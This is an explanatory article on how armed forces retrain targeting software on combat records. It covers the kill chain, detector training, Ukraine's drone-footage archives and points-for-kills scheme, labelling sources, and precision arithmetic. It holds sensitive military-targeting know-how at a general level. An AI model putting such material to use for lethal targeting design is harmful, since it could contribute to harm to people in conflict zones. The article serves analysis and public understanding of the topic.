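# Military data feedback loops: how combat data retrains targeting software and speeds up the kill chain

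## The kill chain and the data feedback loop

A military data feedback loop is a cycle in which an armed force retrains a software model on records from its own operations, then uses the retrained model in later operations. The records can be drone footage, radar images, an analyst's note on a suspected target or an estimate of what a strike hit. The models find or rank possible targets. The idea usually comes with the claims that the models get better with each round and that better models shorten the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The word "loop" often covers half a dozen different things, and nobody can judge either claim without knowing which one is meant.

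### One strike in six steps

The US version of the kill chain is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess (F2T2EA). It began with a speech in October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, told a symposium that early in the 21st century it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the surface of the Earth. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the line became an unofficial slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later.

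An example strike shows what each step involves. The launcher, the farm and the clock times are invented, but the steps follow *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, the US Air Force's manual on selecting and attacking targets.

At 09:10 a drone films a long vehicle under trees beside a farm. The drone is there because intelligence staff expected rocket launchers in the district. Commanders are supposed to have some idea of what a sensor may collect before they task it. This is the find step, and it only produces a candidate for a closer look.

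To fix the target, staff point a second sensor at the farm, this time a radar. They compare the two images, conclude that the vehicle is an enemy rocket launcher, and work out its position precisely enough to aim a weapon. They also estimate how long the launcher will stay within reach, say forty minutes.

The launcher then drives off, and the drone follows it. If cloud breaks the track, staff must fix the launcher's position again and may have to find it again. Once analysts know that a vehicle is a valid target, they can also track it backwards through recorded sensor data to see where it came from. The US Air Force describes this as especially useful in Iraq and Afghanistan. Armed forces therefore had a reason to keep their recordings before anyone wanted to train a model on them.

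In the target step, staff compare the launcher's position with the no-strike list, apply the rules of engagement and the law of war, estimate the harm to civilians nearby, match a weapon to the effect they want, and obtain approval. They also write down what information they will need after the strike. According to the US Air Force, this can be the longest of the six steps because it has so many requirements.

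In the engage step, at 09:41, an officer confirms that the vehicle is hostile and sends the order, an operator acknowledges it, and an aircraft releases a missile. In the assess step, the drone turns back to the road, where its camera shows smoke and then a burnt chassis, and an analyst enters "launcher destroyed" in the record. The estimate behind that entry is called a battle damage assessment. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer, writes for the Modern War Institute that to "destroy" a target in the military sense means that it cannot perform its main function for the remainder of the mission. A photograph taken ten minutes after impact cannot establish that the launcher has been destroyed in this sense.

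Real strikes are less orderly than this. An armed drone that detects a target may complete the find and fix steps almost at once, and the US Air Force advises commanders to run steps at the same time when only minutes remain. Other organisations divide the sequence differently. The US Army's method has four phases (decide, detect, deliver and assess), and an Italian reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, printed in NATO (2016), gives a longer version of F2T2EA with an "exploit" step before the assessment.

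### Planned and time-sensitive targets

US doctrine calls targeting deliberate when staff have enough time to include the target in a plan, and dynamic when they identify it too late for that. These terms replaced "planned" and "immediate" in a revision of the 2002 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*. The hypothetical launcher is a dynamic target. If it had stood in a known garage all week, staff could have scheduled the strike days ahead.

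Air operations run on a schedule called the air tasking order, which usually assigns missions for a 24-hour period. Staff need about 72 to 96 hours to build one, so around five orders are in progress at any moment: one that crews have flown and analysts are assessing, one being carried out, and three at successive stages of preparation. Dynamic targeting happens within the order being carried out and may have to finish in minutes. The US Air Force insists that deliberate and dynamic targeting differ in timing, not in the substance of their steps. It also considers it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones.

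A "time-sensitive" target is one that the joint commander has approved as needing an immediate response, either because it is valuable and fleeting or because it threatens friendly forces. Planned targets can also be time-sensitive. The US Air Force gives the example of a bridge that ground commanders want destroyed at a particular hour to trap an enemy column. In practice, the label had spread to headquarters and communication sites that were important but not urgent, so the service introduced the term "critical target" to distinguish important targets from urgent ones.

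The US Air Force openly acknowledges that hasty attacks carry risks. With less planning time, crews may use a munition that suits the target poorly, staff give less thought to fuse settings and the direction of attack, and aircraft may fly without the jamming and escort that a planned mission would have. The risk to civilians and friendly troops can also rise. Assessment may fall behind the daily rhythm of operations, because it depends on someone collecting, processing and analysing new imagery. That delay affects any attempt to learn from strikes, since evidence on whether a target was what staff believed it to be can arrive after they have moved on to later targets.

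### The software along the chain

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that debates about "military AI" group together systems with little in common, so criticisms of one system are applied to others they don't fit. They have a point, and it applies especially to learning, because only some of these systems learn from data.

An image detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture or video frame and gives each box a class, such as "truck", and a score between 0 and 1. It fits most naturally in the find, fix and track steps, though analysts can also use image software to judge damage in the assess step.

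A decision-support system gathers and ranks information, or recommends actions, for a person who decides. Armed forces have had such systems since the 1970s. The early ones ran on decision trees that experts wrote by hand, while many newer ones contain trained models. Lavender is an Israeli system known mainly through journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. According to Wood and colleagues, it combines phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, then ranks people by score. Palantir says its MetaConstellation combines detectors for imagery, language software for text, and alerts triggered by rules that users write. When a contractor announces an update to a product like that, readers can't tell from the announcement alone whether a model, a rule or a data feed changed.

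Language models are trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables them to summarise intercepted messages, draft reports or answer questions about documents. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes Thunderforge, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit with Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril, which aims to build a prototype based on such models for joint planning and wargaming.

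Palantir's Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting and command platform, combines all of these. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply image recognition to drone footage.

### Training, weights and labels

A detector is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The formula turns the brightness values of an image into boxes and scores. Training sets the weights using examples that carry the right answer, called a label, such as the word "launcher" attached to a rectangle in a photograph.

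One training step goes like this. The detector receives an image of the vehicle at the farm and returns a score of 0.30 for "launcher". The label says that it is a launcher, so the score should have been close to 1. A loss function turns the gap into a number; a common choice is the negative logarithm of the score that the right answer received, here −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. The training software then calculates, for every weight, how the loss would respond to a small change in it, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

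new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Afterwards the same image might score 0.34, with a loss of about 1.08. The software repeats this over thousands or millions of images, until the detector also does well on images it wasn't trained on.

If the label had been "lorry", the score of 0.30 for "launcher" would have been too high, and the same arithmetic would have lowered it. The procedure adjusts the weights to fit the label and has no access to what was really at the farm, the ground truth. The ground truth affects training only insofar as the person or process that made the label got it right.

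The detector's weights don't change while it is in use, no matter how many images it processes. It runs each new image through the formula once and outputs boxes and scores. Retraining changes the weights by repeating the procedure above with new examples. It usually starts from the existing weights rather than from scratch, which engineers often call fine-tuning.

Targeting software needs many training examples. Hanwha Aerospace, a South Korean manufacturer, advertises an anti-tank missile whose target-recognition software was trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that these would amount to between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of video, and ask whether that is enough for a weapon meant to destroy vehicles with people in them. Frames chosen for variety would be more useful than the same number of consecutive frames, as they partly concede. In an article for the Modern War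 Institute, Crifasi cites the lack of large labelled datasets in tactical settings as a reason to be wary of using neural networks for targeting. The feedback loop is attractive because military operations produce footage continuously.

Besides scarcity, another motive is that conditions change. A detector trained on summer images from one region may do badly in snow, or after the enemy starts hanging nets over its vehicles. Engineers call this mismatch between the conditions of training and the conditions of use distribution shift. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) contrasts conventional programs, which are finished on delivery apart from maintenance, with machine learning models, for which people keep labelling data, checking performance and adding new examples as long as the model is in service. Humans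 therefore have a bigger part in machine learning than in ordinary programming, according to the thesis, which calls this ironic given what the word "automation" suggests.

### The five links of the loop

The loop in the strict sense has five links. With the farm launcher as the example, they are:

1. Recording. The drone's footage survives the mission, together with the time, the place, the sensor and whatever the detector and the staff made of the vehicle.
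2. Labelling. A person, or another piece of software, attaches an answer to the footage: a box marked "launcher", or a note that the detector had wrongly called it a lorry.
3. Retraining. Engineers put the labelled footage into the training data and run the training procedure, which produces a new set of weights.
4. Testing and release. Someone compares the new version with the old one on images kept out of training and decides whether it may replace the old one. A test or approval that a version must pass at this point is a release gate.
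5. Use that creates new records. Units install the new version, it processes the next missions' imagery, and those missions leave footage for another round.

Each link can fail even when the others work. A force may store petabytes of video that nobody labels. Or it may label the video and retrain the software, but leave the new version on a laboratory server because no one has authority to install it. In both cases, the data does not improve the software used in combat.

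The definition also requires the new examples to come from operations. Helsing, a German company, flew its Centaur software on a Gripen fighter and reports that the software takes in decades of virtual air combat within 24 hours. That experience comes from a simulator, so Centaur would meet the definition only if Helsing retrained it on recordings of real missions and flew the retrained version.

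### Boyd's loop is something else

Military writers who mention a "loop" usually mean the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), described by John Boyd, a US Air Force pilot who became a theorist of war. A fighter pilot sees the other aircraft, works out what it is doing, chooses a manoeuvre, flies it, and looks again. In the briefing slides collected in Slightly East of New's *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2017), Boyd argued that a side which works at a faster tempo than its opponent and gets "inside" the opponent's cycle will seem ambiguous and unpredictable, and that confusion and disorder follow.

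John Boyd was slow to define the OODA loop. Slightly East of New's *Influence strategies* counts 319 slides made before his last briefing, of which only five used "OODA loop" as a phrase on its own, none with a definition. The first written definition came in January 1996. This delay may be why a cruder version, that the shorter loop always wins, became so popular. *OODA Loop* (2010), published by the operations research society INFORMS, objects to that summary.

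Boyd's loop is a cycle of decisions that doesn't require software. People can learn from going through it; for example, a pilot who has been fooled once by a feint orients differently the next time. Wood and colleagues place decision-support software mostly in the observe and orient phases, where it turns raw intelligence into a coherent picture, and then in the decide phase, where it ranks options. A system can do this for years without being retrained, using fixed weights or the hand-written rules of the 1970s.

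The data feedback loop connects to Boyd's decision cycle when the results of an action are used to retrain the model that informs decisions. *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions* (Preece, Armstrong and Ashelford, 2018), from work sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence, shows this connection in a diagram of Boyd's cycle with a trained model added. The orient stage is split between the model and human judgement, and the action produces "feedback data" that describe its results. These results are added to the training data if they indicate a need for retraining. Without this link, Boyd's cycle would still run, but the model would never change.

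Preece and colleagues also distinguish two delays that people tend to merge when they talk about "speeding up the loop". The first is the time between the input data and the action, which for a strike is the length of the kill chain up to the engage step. The second is the time between the action and the use of its feedback data, which is how long a mission takes to show up in a new version of the model. Either delay can change without the other. A unit that runs the chain thirty times a day and receives a new detector every two weeks completes 420 chains on each version. Receiving one every week would give the unit a fresher detector but would not necessarily shorten any of those chains. Halving the time for approvals would shorten every chain without changing the model.

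### Five cases

Comparing the model's outputs for identical input before and after a change settles most disputes about what belongs in the loop. The case qualifies if the outputs differ because records from operations changed the model's weights.

| Case | What changes | The model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| An operator corrects the aim after a miss | The next shot | No change |
| Staff update a target database | The entries that people and software look up | No change |
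| A language model reads last week's reports | The text supplied along with the question | No change |
| Engineers redesign a screen after complaints | What operators see, and how fast they find it | No change |
| Engineers retrain a detector on last week's footage and reinstall it | The detector | Change |

Only the detector meets the strict definition. The other four are still worth considering, and two of them can look much like learning to an outside observer.

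A database update is the easiest kind of update to mistake for retraining. Clearview AI, a US company that offered its face-recognition service to Ukraine, claims to hold two billion images of faces from Russian social media. Face-recognition software generally turns a face into a list of numbers and searches a collection for the closest match. Once a soldier's photograph is added to the collection, the software can identify him without any change to its weights, and removing the photograph takes that ability away. A wrongly labelled training example is much harder to undo, because its influence is spread over many weights, and deleting the file from the archive afterwards does not change those weights.

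A language model can use last week's reports without being retrained on them. Someone puts the reports in front of the question, and the model processes both as one long input. Its answers on Monday may be far better informed than its answers on Friday, and a user might reasonably say that it has learned what happened at the weekend. But its weights have not changed, and without the reports its answers go back to Friday's. Training the model on the reports would change its weights, and if the retrained model then went back to the analysts, the process would become part of the feedback loop.

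A better screen layout can improve decisions more than a better detector would. The redesign does not itself change the model, though it can affect a later round of training if operators' clicks on that screen serve as labels. Similarly, if an officer raises the minimum score for displaying a detection from 0.5 to 0.6, the list on the screen becomes shorter, but the model and its scores stay the same.

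People reasonably call all of these feedback. In engineering, the word has long meant any arrangement in which the result of an action influences the next one, as with a thermostat or a gunner who corrects after a miss. The US Air Force uses this broad sense when it writes that "from assessment back to planning, feedback forms a continuous loop", meaning that the results of strikes reach planners, who change the plan. A statement that is true in this broad sense can be mistaken for a claim that the software is retrained. For example, "the system learns from every strike" may mean only that an analyst enters the outcome of every strike in a database, which is useful but doesn't require retraining.

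### Retraining in rounds and learning while in use

In the five links, retraining happens in rounds. For example, units use version 7 of a detector for some weeks while engineers prepare version 8 from the accumulated records, and then version 8 replaces version 7. The data a detector processes cannot change it between updates.

A model can also learn continuously while it is in use, adjusting its weights after each example or small batch. Computer scientists call this online learning. It could let the software adapt quickly. If the enemy changes its camouflage in the morning, the detector could in principle adjust by noon. In practice, the labels would have to arrive just as fast, and strike assessments often come late. Continuous learning also makes the model harder to check. The weights a tester approves on Monday will have changed by Tuesday, and two drones that take off with identical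 software and fly over different valleys will return with different detectors. An investigator who asks months later why the software marked a certain vehicle would need a saved copy of the weights from that minute.

Public descriptions of how military systems separate use from retraining are rare. *Train the Trainers* (2026) gives one of the clearer ones, in a proposal for language-model software to help soldiers give each other mental health support in the field. After a deployment or training cycle, the system would collect its assessments, the decisions people made, and comments from the soldiers who act as peer trainers. Fine-tuning would then take place between operational cycles, and the system's behaviour would not change during use. The proposal gives stability, safety and reliability as the reasons. It describes only a design and is not evidence of how targeting systems work, but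 the same reasons would apply at least as strongly to software that helps choose targets.

The boundary between retraining in rounds and continuous learning is less sharp than the names imply. A team that retrains its software every night and reinstalls it every morning is formally working in rounds, but it has very little time to test each version. The two designs differ in whether there is a fixed version that someone can examine before units rely on it. Without a fixed version, reviewers have nothing to approve or block before release.

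When software is retrained in rounds, someone also has to decide when the next round is due, and US rules leave that largely open. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) tested the Pentagon's rules for buying software on a hypothetical "Targeting AI" and found clear provisions for monitoring and updating a system in service. A White House budget office memorandum also requires agencies to keep monitoring the AI they buy, but it sets no baseline for recognising distribution shift and no threshold of lost performance at which an agency must retrain.

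## How combat records become training data

The drone that filmed the launcher at the farm may have brought back an hour of video. Before engineers can train a detector on that video, someone has to keep it, move it to a computer where they can work on it, clear it for their use, pick out the parts worth training on, and label them. Most military recordings never get through all these steps, often because no one keeps them. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, report that American warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data every day. They quote the chief technology officer of the US Naval Surface Forces as saying that "we are capturing minuscule percentages of that data" and therefore cannot use it to train any model.

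### Where recordings drop out

Even large armed forces run short of storage for the data. Russian forces relied heavily on Western servers, which limited how much drone footage they could save, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. Ukraine uses cloud systems outside the country.

The footage also has to leave the unit that shot it. Ukrainian recordings are scattered across databases and units, though Ukraine is probably ahead of Russia in bringing them together. Secrecy makes this harder, because armed forces run separate networks for different levels of classification, and nobody can simply copy a recording from a secret network to a contractor's laptop. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield*, Robert Shaffer, deputy director of intelligence at US Space Command, says his toughest problem is getting AI to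 the material it needs "in the right enclave", meaning inside a network cleared for that material. He was speaking mainly about models in use, but training needs the same access. A drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press that forces are cautious because the images can reveal where they operate, how they fight and what they are targeting.

Much of the data that survives is of little use for training. An hour of video over a quiet road, at 30 frames per second, contains 108,000 nearly identical frames. The software's purpose determines which frames are worth keeping. Another National Guard developer, "Jack", points out that spotting a Shahed (the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers) at long range is a different problem from tracking a quadcopter at 200 metres, and that thermal images at night need their own training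 and testing. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes drones that navigate by matching images of terrain, said that a team of AI engineers given this "magical data" will ask what you are trying to do with it.

Someone then has to label the frames. Walrus says cleaning, labelling and training are together the most expensive and time-consuming part of the work. In his experience, good labels matter far more than a good model.

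### Ukraine's archive

Ukraine is the best-documented case of a country moving its recordings through these stages, but the published figures for its archive are easy to confuse. The Japan Times (2024) reported in December that OCHI, a nonprofit Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected 2 million hours (228 years) of footage since 2022. Eighteen months later, *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) used the same number for a different system, a government portal that gives allies "direct access" to over 2 million hours, with more than five terabytes added every day.

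The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes a much smaller collection of 5 million annotated frames, equal to about 46 hours of video at 30 frames per second. At that rate, OCHI's 2 million hours would contain roughly 43,000 times as many frames. The ratio illustrates how much larger a video archive can be than a set of annotated examples, but it doesn't measure how much footage Ukraine discards, because the ministry did not draw its frames from OCHI's collection.

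The ministry, which owns the data, uses the word "frames", but some retellings of a New York Times report refer to videos. УНІАН's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ* reports 5 million videos. If each video lasted ten seconds at 30 frames per second, the archive would contain 300 times as many frames. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos* refers to videos in its headline and frames in its text.

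Even the five terabytes a day that Ritters reports for Ukraine are a thirtieth of what the US Navy's ships produce. The comparison is rough, since raw sensor data take up more space than compressed video. But Ukraine trains models with less data, so a lack of data doesn't explain why the navy mostly can't use its data for training.

Most of the ministry's frames come from DELTA, the battle management system in which Ukrainian units share targets, maps and live video. The ministry's Avengers software, which detects enemy equipment in that video, was finding 12,000 targets a week in September 2024, according to LB.ua's *Штучний інтелект допомагає бійцям ЗСУ виявляти 12 тисяч ворожих цілей щотижня* (2024). Its developers were still training it on new data to recognise tanks hidden in woods and infantry fighting vehicles on dirt roads. By August 2026 the system processed more than 100,000 video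 streams from drones each month. This creates a data feedback loop, in which DELTA's footage trains the detector and the new DELTA video it analyses supplies more training examples.

The ministry also says the software detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. To calculate that, someone must have counted the targets it missed, and the announcement does not explain who counted them or how.

### Training on footage without taking it away

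On 12 March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, offered this material to Ukrainian companies and foreign partners. LB.ua's *Міністр оборони* (2026) reports that they would train models on millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights, without direct access to the underlying sensitive databases. The legal basis is Cabinet Resolution 310. Sud.ua's *Кабмін запустив експеримент із розвитку військових технологій на основі штучного інтелекту* reports that the resolution sets up a two-year trial, lets Ukrainian firms take part for free, and allows the ministry to admit foreign defence ministries by treaty or separate agreement. The resolution bans any access to the ministry's databases of digital content that would let a user copy, extract or distribute them.

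Companies reach the data through two platforms. Brave1 Dataroom opened in January 2026 and concentrates on visual and thermal images of aerial targets, mainly for drones that intercept Shaheds. Brave1, the state's defence technology cluster, built the Dataroom with two ministries, the armed forces, a military intelligence research institute and Palantir, the maker of Maven. More than 100 Ukrainian companies had access by June, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Avengers Labs, which the Ministry of Defence opened to Ukrainian companies in August 2026, comes from the team behind DELTA and also covers tanks, artillery, air defence systems and infantry.

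On Avengers Labs, a company trains its model in a "sandbox", an isolated computing environment. УНІАН describes a menu of labelled material, with entries such as tanks in winter or trucks at night. The company tests the model by counting false alarms and missed targets. The footage stays in the sandbox, but once the results are good enough, the company can export the model's weights and load them into a drone's fire-control computer.

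Britain was the first foreign government to gain access to Ukraine's AI training platform. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Britain signed an agreement on 24 August 2026 and that its defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses a month later. Ukraine had shared training data with allies before, but not access to the systems used to train models on it. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) adds that Britain is considering using the data for decision support as well as for guiding drones. *Шесть миллионов кадров* (2026), published by Украина.ру, a Russian state outlet hostile to Kyiv, names Denmark as a partner alongside Britain.

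In March it was still unclear what Ukraine would charge for the data. According to Fakti.bg, the data is free, but companies must give the Ukrainian army licences for any software they develop with it.

Ritters' phrase "direct access" does not fit the published terms. Ukraine's defence ministry told Livingstone that British companies cannot download the dataset, and that the ministry anonymises the data and delays its release to avoid endangering people who are still fighting. Ukraine advertises the data as constantly updated, but the longer the delay, the less current the data is when released.

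The ban on taking footage away keeps the pictures, and whatever they reveal about Ukrainian positions and methods, inside a perimeter. But much of their value to a manufacturer leaves with the weights of the trained model. A company that trained a good detector in October will still have it if Kyiv withdraws access in November, though it would lose the next round of training. Steckler and Winter-Levy's central argument is that partners who leave lose the stream of data they need to keep their models current, which turns a possible one-time sale into a continuing relationship. They list the ageing of battlefield data among the limits on Ukraine's leverage. That ageing also brings partners back, at least for as long as the war supplies new footage.

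### Half a million hours in Virginia

In June 2026, Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, added a collection of Ukrainian footage to the library of curated datasets that government and commercial partners use to train models, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). Kyiv Post reports that the collection holds more than 500,000 hours of "pre-labeled" video and that military organisations and NATO members are among those who can get access.

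This does not necessarily break the rule that nobody may take the videos, because Resolution 310 covers only databases that belong to the defence ministry. Ukrainian drone footage has never been in one place. OCHI's collection belongs to a nonprofit, units keep their own recordings, and both sides have posted clips online since 2022. Footage from any of these sources could reach an American company without breaching the resolution, as could footage that left Ukraine before the resolution existed. If the library came out of the ministry's databases after March, and customers can copy it, the two sets of terms would conflict. Whether they do depends on the library's origin and the licence that came with it, so a customer ought to ask for both.

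Whatever the legal answer, the library weakens Ukraine's bargaining position for older footage, because a partner who wants pictures of Russian tanks from past years can get them there instead, but it does not replace new material from DELTA.

The difference in hours between the American collection (500,000) and the ministry's (46) doesn't measure the difference in quality, because "labelled" can mean a box around every vehicle in every frame or one tag for a whole clip ("tank, thermal, night"). A detector that must learn where a tank is in the picture gets much more from the boxes.

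### Points for filmed hits

Ukraine rewards its drone units for documenting their strikes. Under the Army of Drones Bonus scheme, or "ePoints", units earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on drones and other equipment in a state-run online marketplace. The scheme began as a pilot in August 2024, and by April 2026 about 95% of drone units used it, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026). Officials say the resulting dataset of verified strikes is also used to train AI models.

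A claim needs at least two supporting videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game, with points and prizes* (2026), a Washington Post report, describes a claim from April. The attack drone's camera shows a Russian soldier raising his hands above his head and starting to run before the picture cuts out. A surveillance drone films his body lying in the field. The Washington Post could not independently verify the videos. Staff from the digital ministry and the state communications service checked such claims in 2025; Brave1 now verifies the hits that units enter in DELTA, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site.

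This is a better training record than most armies have of their strikes, because it links a picture of the target before impact to a picture of the result, and someone outside the unit has looked at both. Macaulay (2026), in *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data*, counts around 820,000 verified drone strikes in 2025. Fedorov credits the scheme with bringing in high-quality data from the battlefield. That makes sense, because a crew that might once have flown its surveillance drone on to the next job now has a reason to stay and film.

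Drone units also have a reason to prefer targets they can film. In *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025), a pilot named Denys N. lists reasons a strike may lack a second view: the attack drone's feed dies just before impact, the surveillance drone is busy correcting artillery fire, or the terrain hides the spot. Another drone operator says his regiment flies 10 or 15 kilometres behind the front, where nobody can confirm the result, and those missions earn nothing. Footage from such flights may well survive in DELTA, but it lacks the confirmed outcome that makes a strike record valuable. The verified set therefore probably holds too few targets that are far behind the front, obscured or badly filmed, which are the ones a detector most needs in its training data.

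The point values influence which targets crews go after. At first a dead infantryman was worth 3 points, and Shevko reports that some teams chased armoured vehicles while enemy infantry came dangerously close. Commanders argued about the value, and it rose to 6 and then to 12. If a tank was worth 40 points throughout, its value fell from about 13 infantrymen to just over 3. Accounts differ on when the increases took effect. Shevko reports that the value was already 12 in June 2025, while Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program* dates a doubling to September. Enemy drone pilots, once worth 3.2 points, are now worth twice as much as infantrymen. After each change, the footage that earns points should show more of the targets whose value rose.

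The strength of this effect is uncertain. Shevko's article, an opinion piece based on interviews, shows that crews respond to the incentive but doesn't measure how their response affects the training data. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs Brave1, says that Russian forces pulled their vehicles back from the front and relied more on small groups of infantry. That would have put more infantry in the footage regardless of how the scheme rewarded each target. Because the military need and the reward changed in the same direction, their effects are hard to separate using the scheme's own records.

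The points system also grades damage. Janes, the defence publisher, reports 20 points for immobilising a main battle tank and 40 for destroying one. That distinction would be useful for training software to assess strikes. But the crew that reports the damage gets twice as much equipment credit for the higher grade, so the accuracy of the grade depends on the people who check the video. The categories for soldiers are coarser. Emil Kastehelmi, an analyst with the Finnish Black Bird Group, points out that Ukraine's casualty reports don't separate the dead from the wounded.

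Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has extended the scheme beyond drone strikes to reconnaissance, ground robots, snipers and air defence. This gives more units a reason to record what they do.

### Where labels come from

Labels come from paid annotators, from soldiers who mark what they saw, and from decisions that software logs while people work. The source matters because training treats each label as correct.

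Paid annotation is the most visible expense. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, gave Enabled Intelligence a labelling contract worth $100 million a year over seven years, according to StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2026). Such contracts pay for many hours of work. If each frame takes one minute, labelling 5 million frames takes about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 46 people. Difficult frames take longer, and careful projects have a second person relabel some of them.

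Full-time annotators can draw tight, consistent boxes, and their employer can measure how often they agree. But they have only the picture. An annotator looking at a long shape under trees has neither the radar image that identified the launcher at the farm nor the track of where it went afterwards, so two annotators can agree that a decoy is a real launcher.

Steckler and Winter-Levy list annotation by operators with direct combat experience among the strengths of Ukraine's data. A pilot who followed a vehicle for half an hour has seen it stop, raise its tubes and fire, and doesn't have to guess what it was from one frame. The military may pay nothing extra for these labels, but making them takes time from tired people who are needed elsewhere, and memories of a busy night fade by morning. Soldiers also have a stake in how an object is labeled when the label earns their unit drones. A soldier's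 word is usually worth more than a contractor's for deciding what an object was, but a contractor is the better choice for tracing its exact outline in the image.

Logged decisions provide training labels with little extra work, because people make the decisions anyway. An analyst accepts or dismisses a detection, an officer approves a target, and the system saves the click. This can supply far more labels than any annotation budget, but a click records a decision, which is weaker evidence about the object than it seems. An analyst may dismiss a correct detection of a launcher because it is out of range or because another crew is already on its way. If engineers then treat the dismissal as "not a launcher", they train the detector to overlook launchers. The remedy is to record the reason for each decision, although this adds a second or two to the analyst's work.

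The ePoints records mix these types. A soldier makes the claim, software logs it during ordinary work, and an official checks it against two videos. I still would not call the result ground truth.

The videos can show that a drone hit a person, but it is harder to tell from them who that person was. Even in the April case, the Washington Post wrote only that he appeared to be an infantryman.

### Combat footage and synthetic images

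Armed forces that lack combat footage can record their own vehicles on exercises or generate synthetic images, in which a computer draws a launcher, the trees around it and the weather. Euromaidan Press mentions American developers who use satellite images, terrain footage and mock-up targets.

Combat footage shows behaviour that is hard to stage, such as a soldier jumping aside or a driver swerving to avoid a drone, two examples given by UNITED24 Media. It also shows how the enemy actually uses its equipment. Russian crews weld cages and improvised armour onto their tanks, and CEPA, a US think tank, notes that software trained on older pictures may not recognise the result as a tank. The footage also includes video degraded by jamming. Engineers call the loss of performance between simulation and reality the "sim-to-real gap", and Macaulay describes sophisticated Western drones that failed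 in Ukrainian conditions.

The case for synthetic data is stronger than sellers of combat footage suggest. A generated image comes with an exact label because the program that draws a launcher under trees records its outline to the pixel. Annotators don't have to guess, and no tariff skews the selection of images. Engineers can generate examples that combat rarely supplies, such as a vehicle the enemy has shown at a parade but not yet sent to the front, or thousands of farm lorries that a detector must learn to ignore. They can also show the same tank in snow, rain and dusk to test which conditions make the software fail. Security classification is less of an obstacle too. Exercises provide similarly reliable labels for real camera images, since the people who parked the vehicles know what they are.

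Steckler and Winter-Levy say that synthetic data cannot reliably replace combat data today, though they acknowledge that it is improving rapidly. They offer no measured comparison of the two. Peter Kant, the head of Enabled Intelligence, told DefenseScoop that his collection stands out because "it's real – not simulated", but he is selling it, and the Ukrainian government also benefits if the data it offers is scarce. Steckler and Winter-Levy's claim is plausible for the front in Ukraine in 2026, but much less secure as a general rule.

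Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that American and Israeli combat data, mostly from overhead surveillance and operations against weaker opponents, cannot substitute for Ukraine's record of conventional war. By the same reasoning, video of tree lines and trenches in Donetsk may be a poor guide to a war among islands, and synthetic images of the relevant coast might be more useful. But engineers have to specify what synthetic images show, and few would have thought to include cages on tanks before Russian crews began welding them on.

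## How much retraining on combat data improves a model

After retraining a detector on labelled combat footage, a force has to test whether the detector improved. A detector can miss a launcher that is there or report one that isn't, so one number cannot describe its performance. Recall is the share of real targets it finds, the false-alarm rate is the share of other objects it wrongly reports as targets, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Analysts notice precision most because they have to look at every alarm.

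### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a drone films 10,000 objects in a district. Of these, 100 are military vehicles, and the rest are things like farm lorries, sheds and haystacks. A detector with 90% recall finds 90 of the vehicles. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, it also flags 198 of the other 9,900 objects. The analyst gets 288 alarms, of which 90 are correct, so precision is 31%.

Engineers then retrain the detector and halve its false-alarm rate, which would be a very good result for one round. False alarms fall to 99, and precision rises to about 48%, so most alarms are still false. For nine in ten alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, a twentieth of its original level.

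| Case | Vehicles among 10,000 objects | Recall | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 100 | 90% | 2% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Retraining halves the false-alarm rate | 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Retraining raises recall instead | 100 | 99% | 2% | 99 | 198 | 33% |
| Staff raise the minimum score, no retraining | 100 | 80% | 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
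| Original detector over an armoured column | 1,000 | 90% | 2% | 900 | 180 | 83% |

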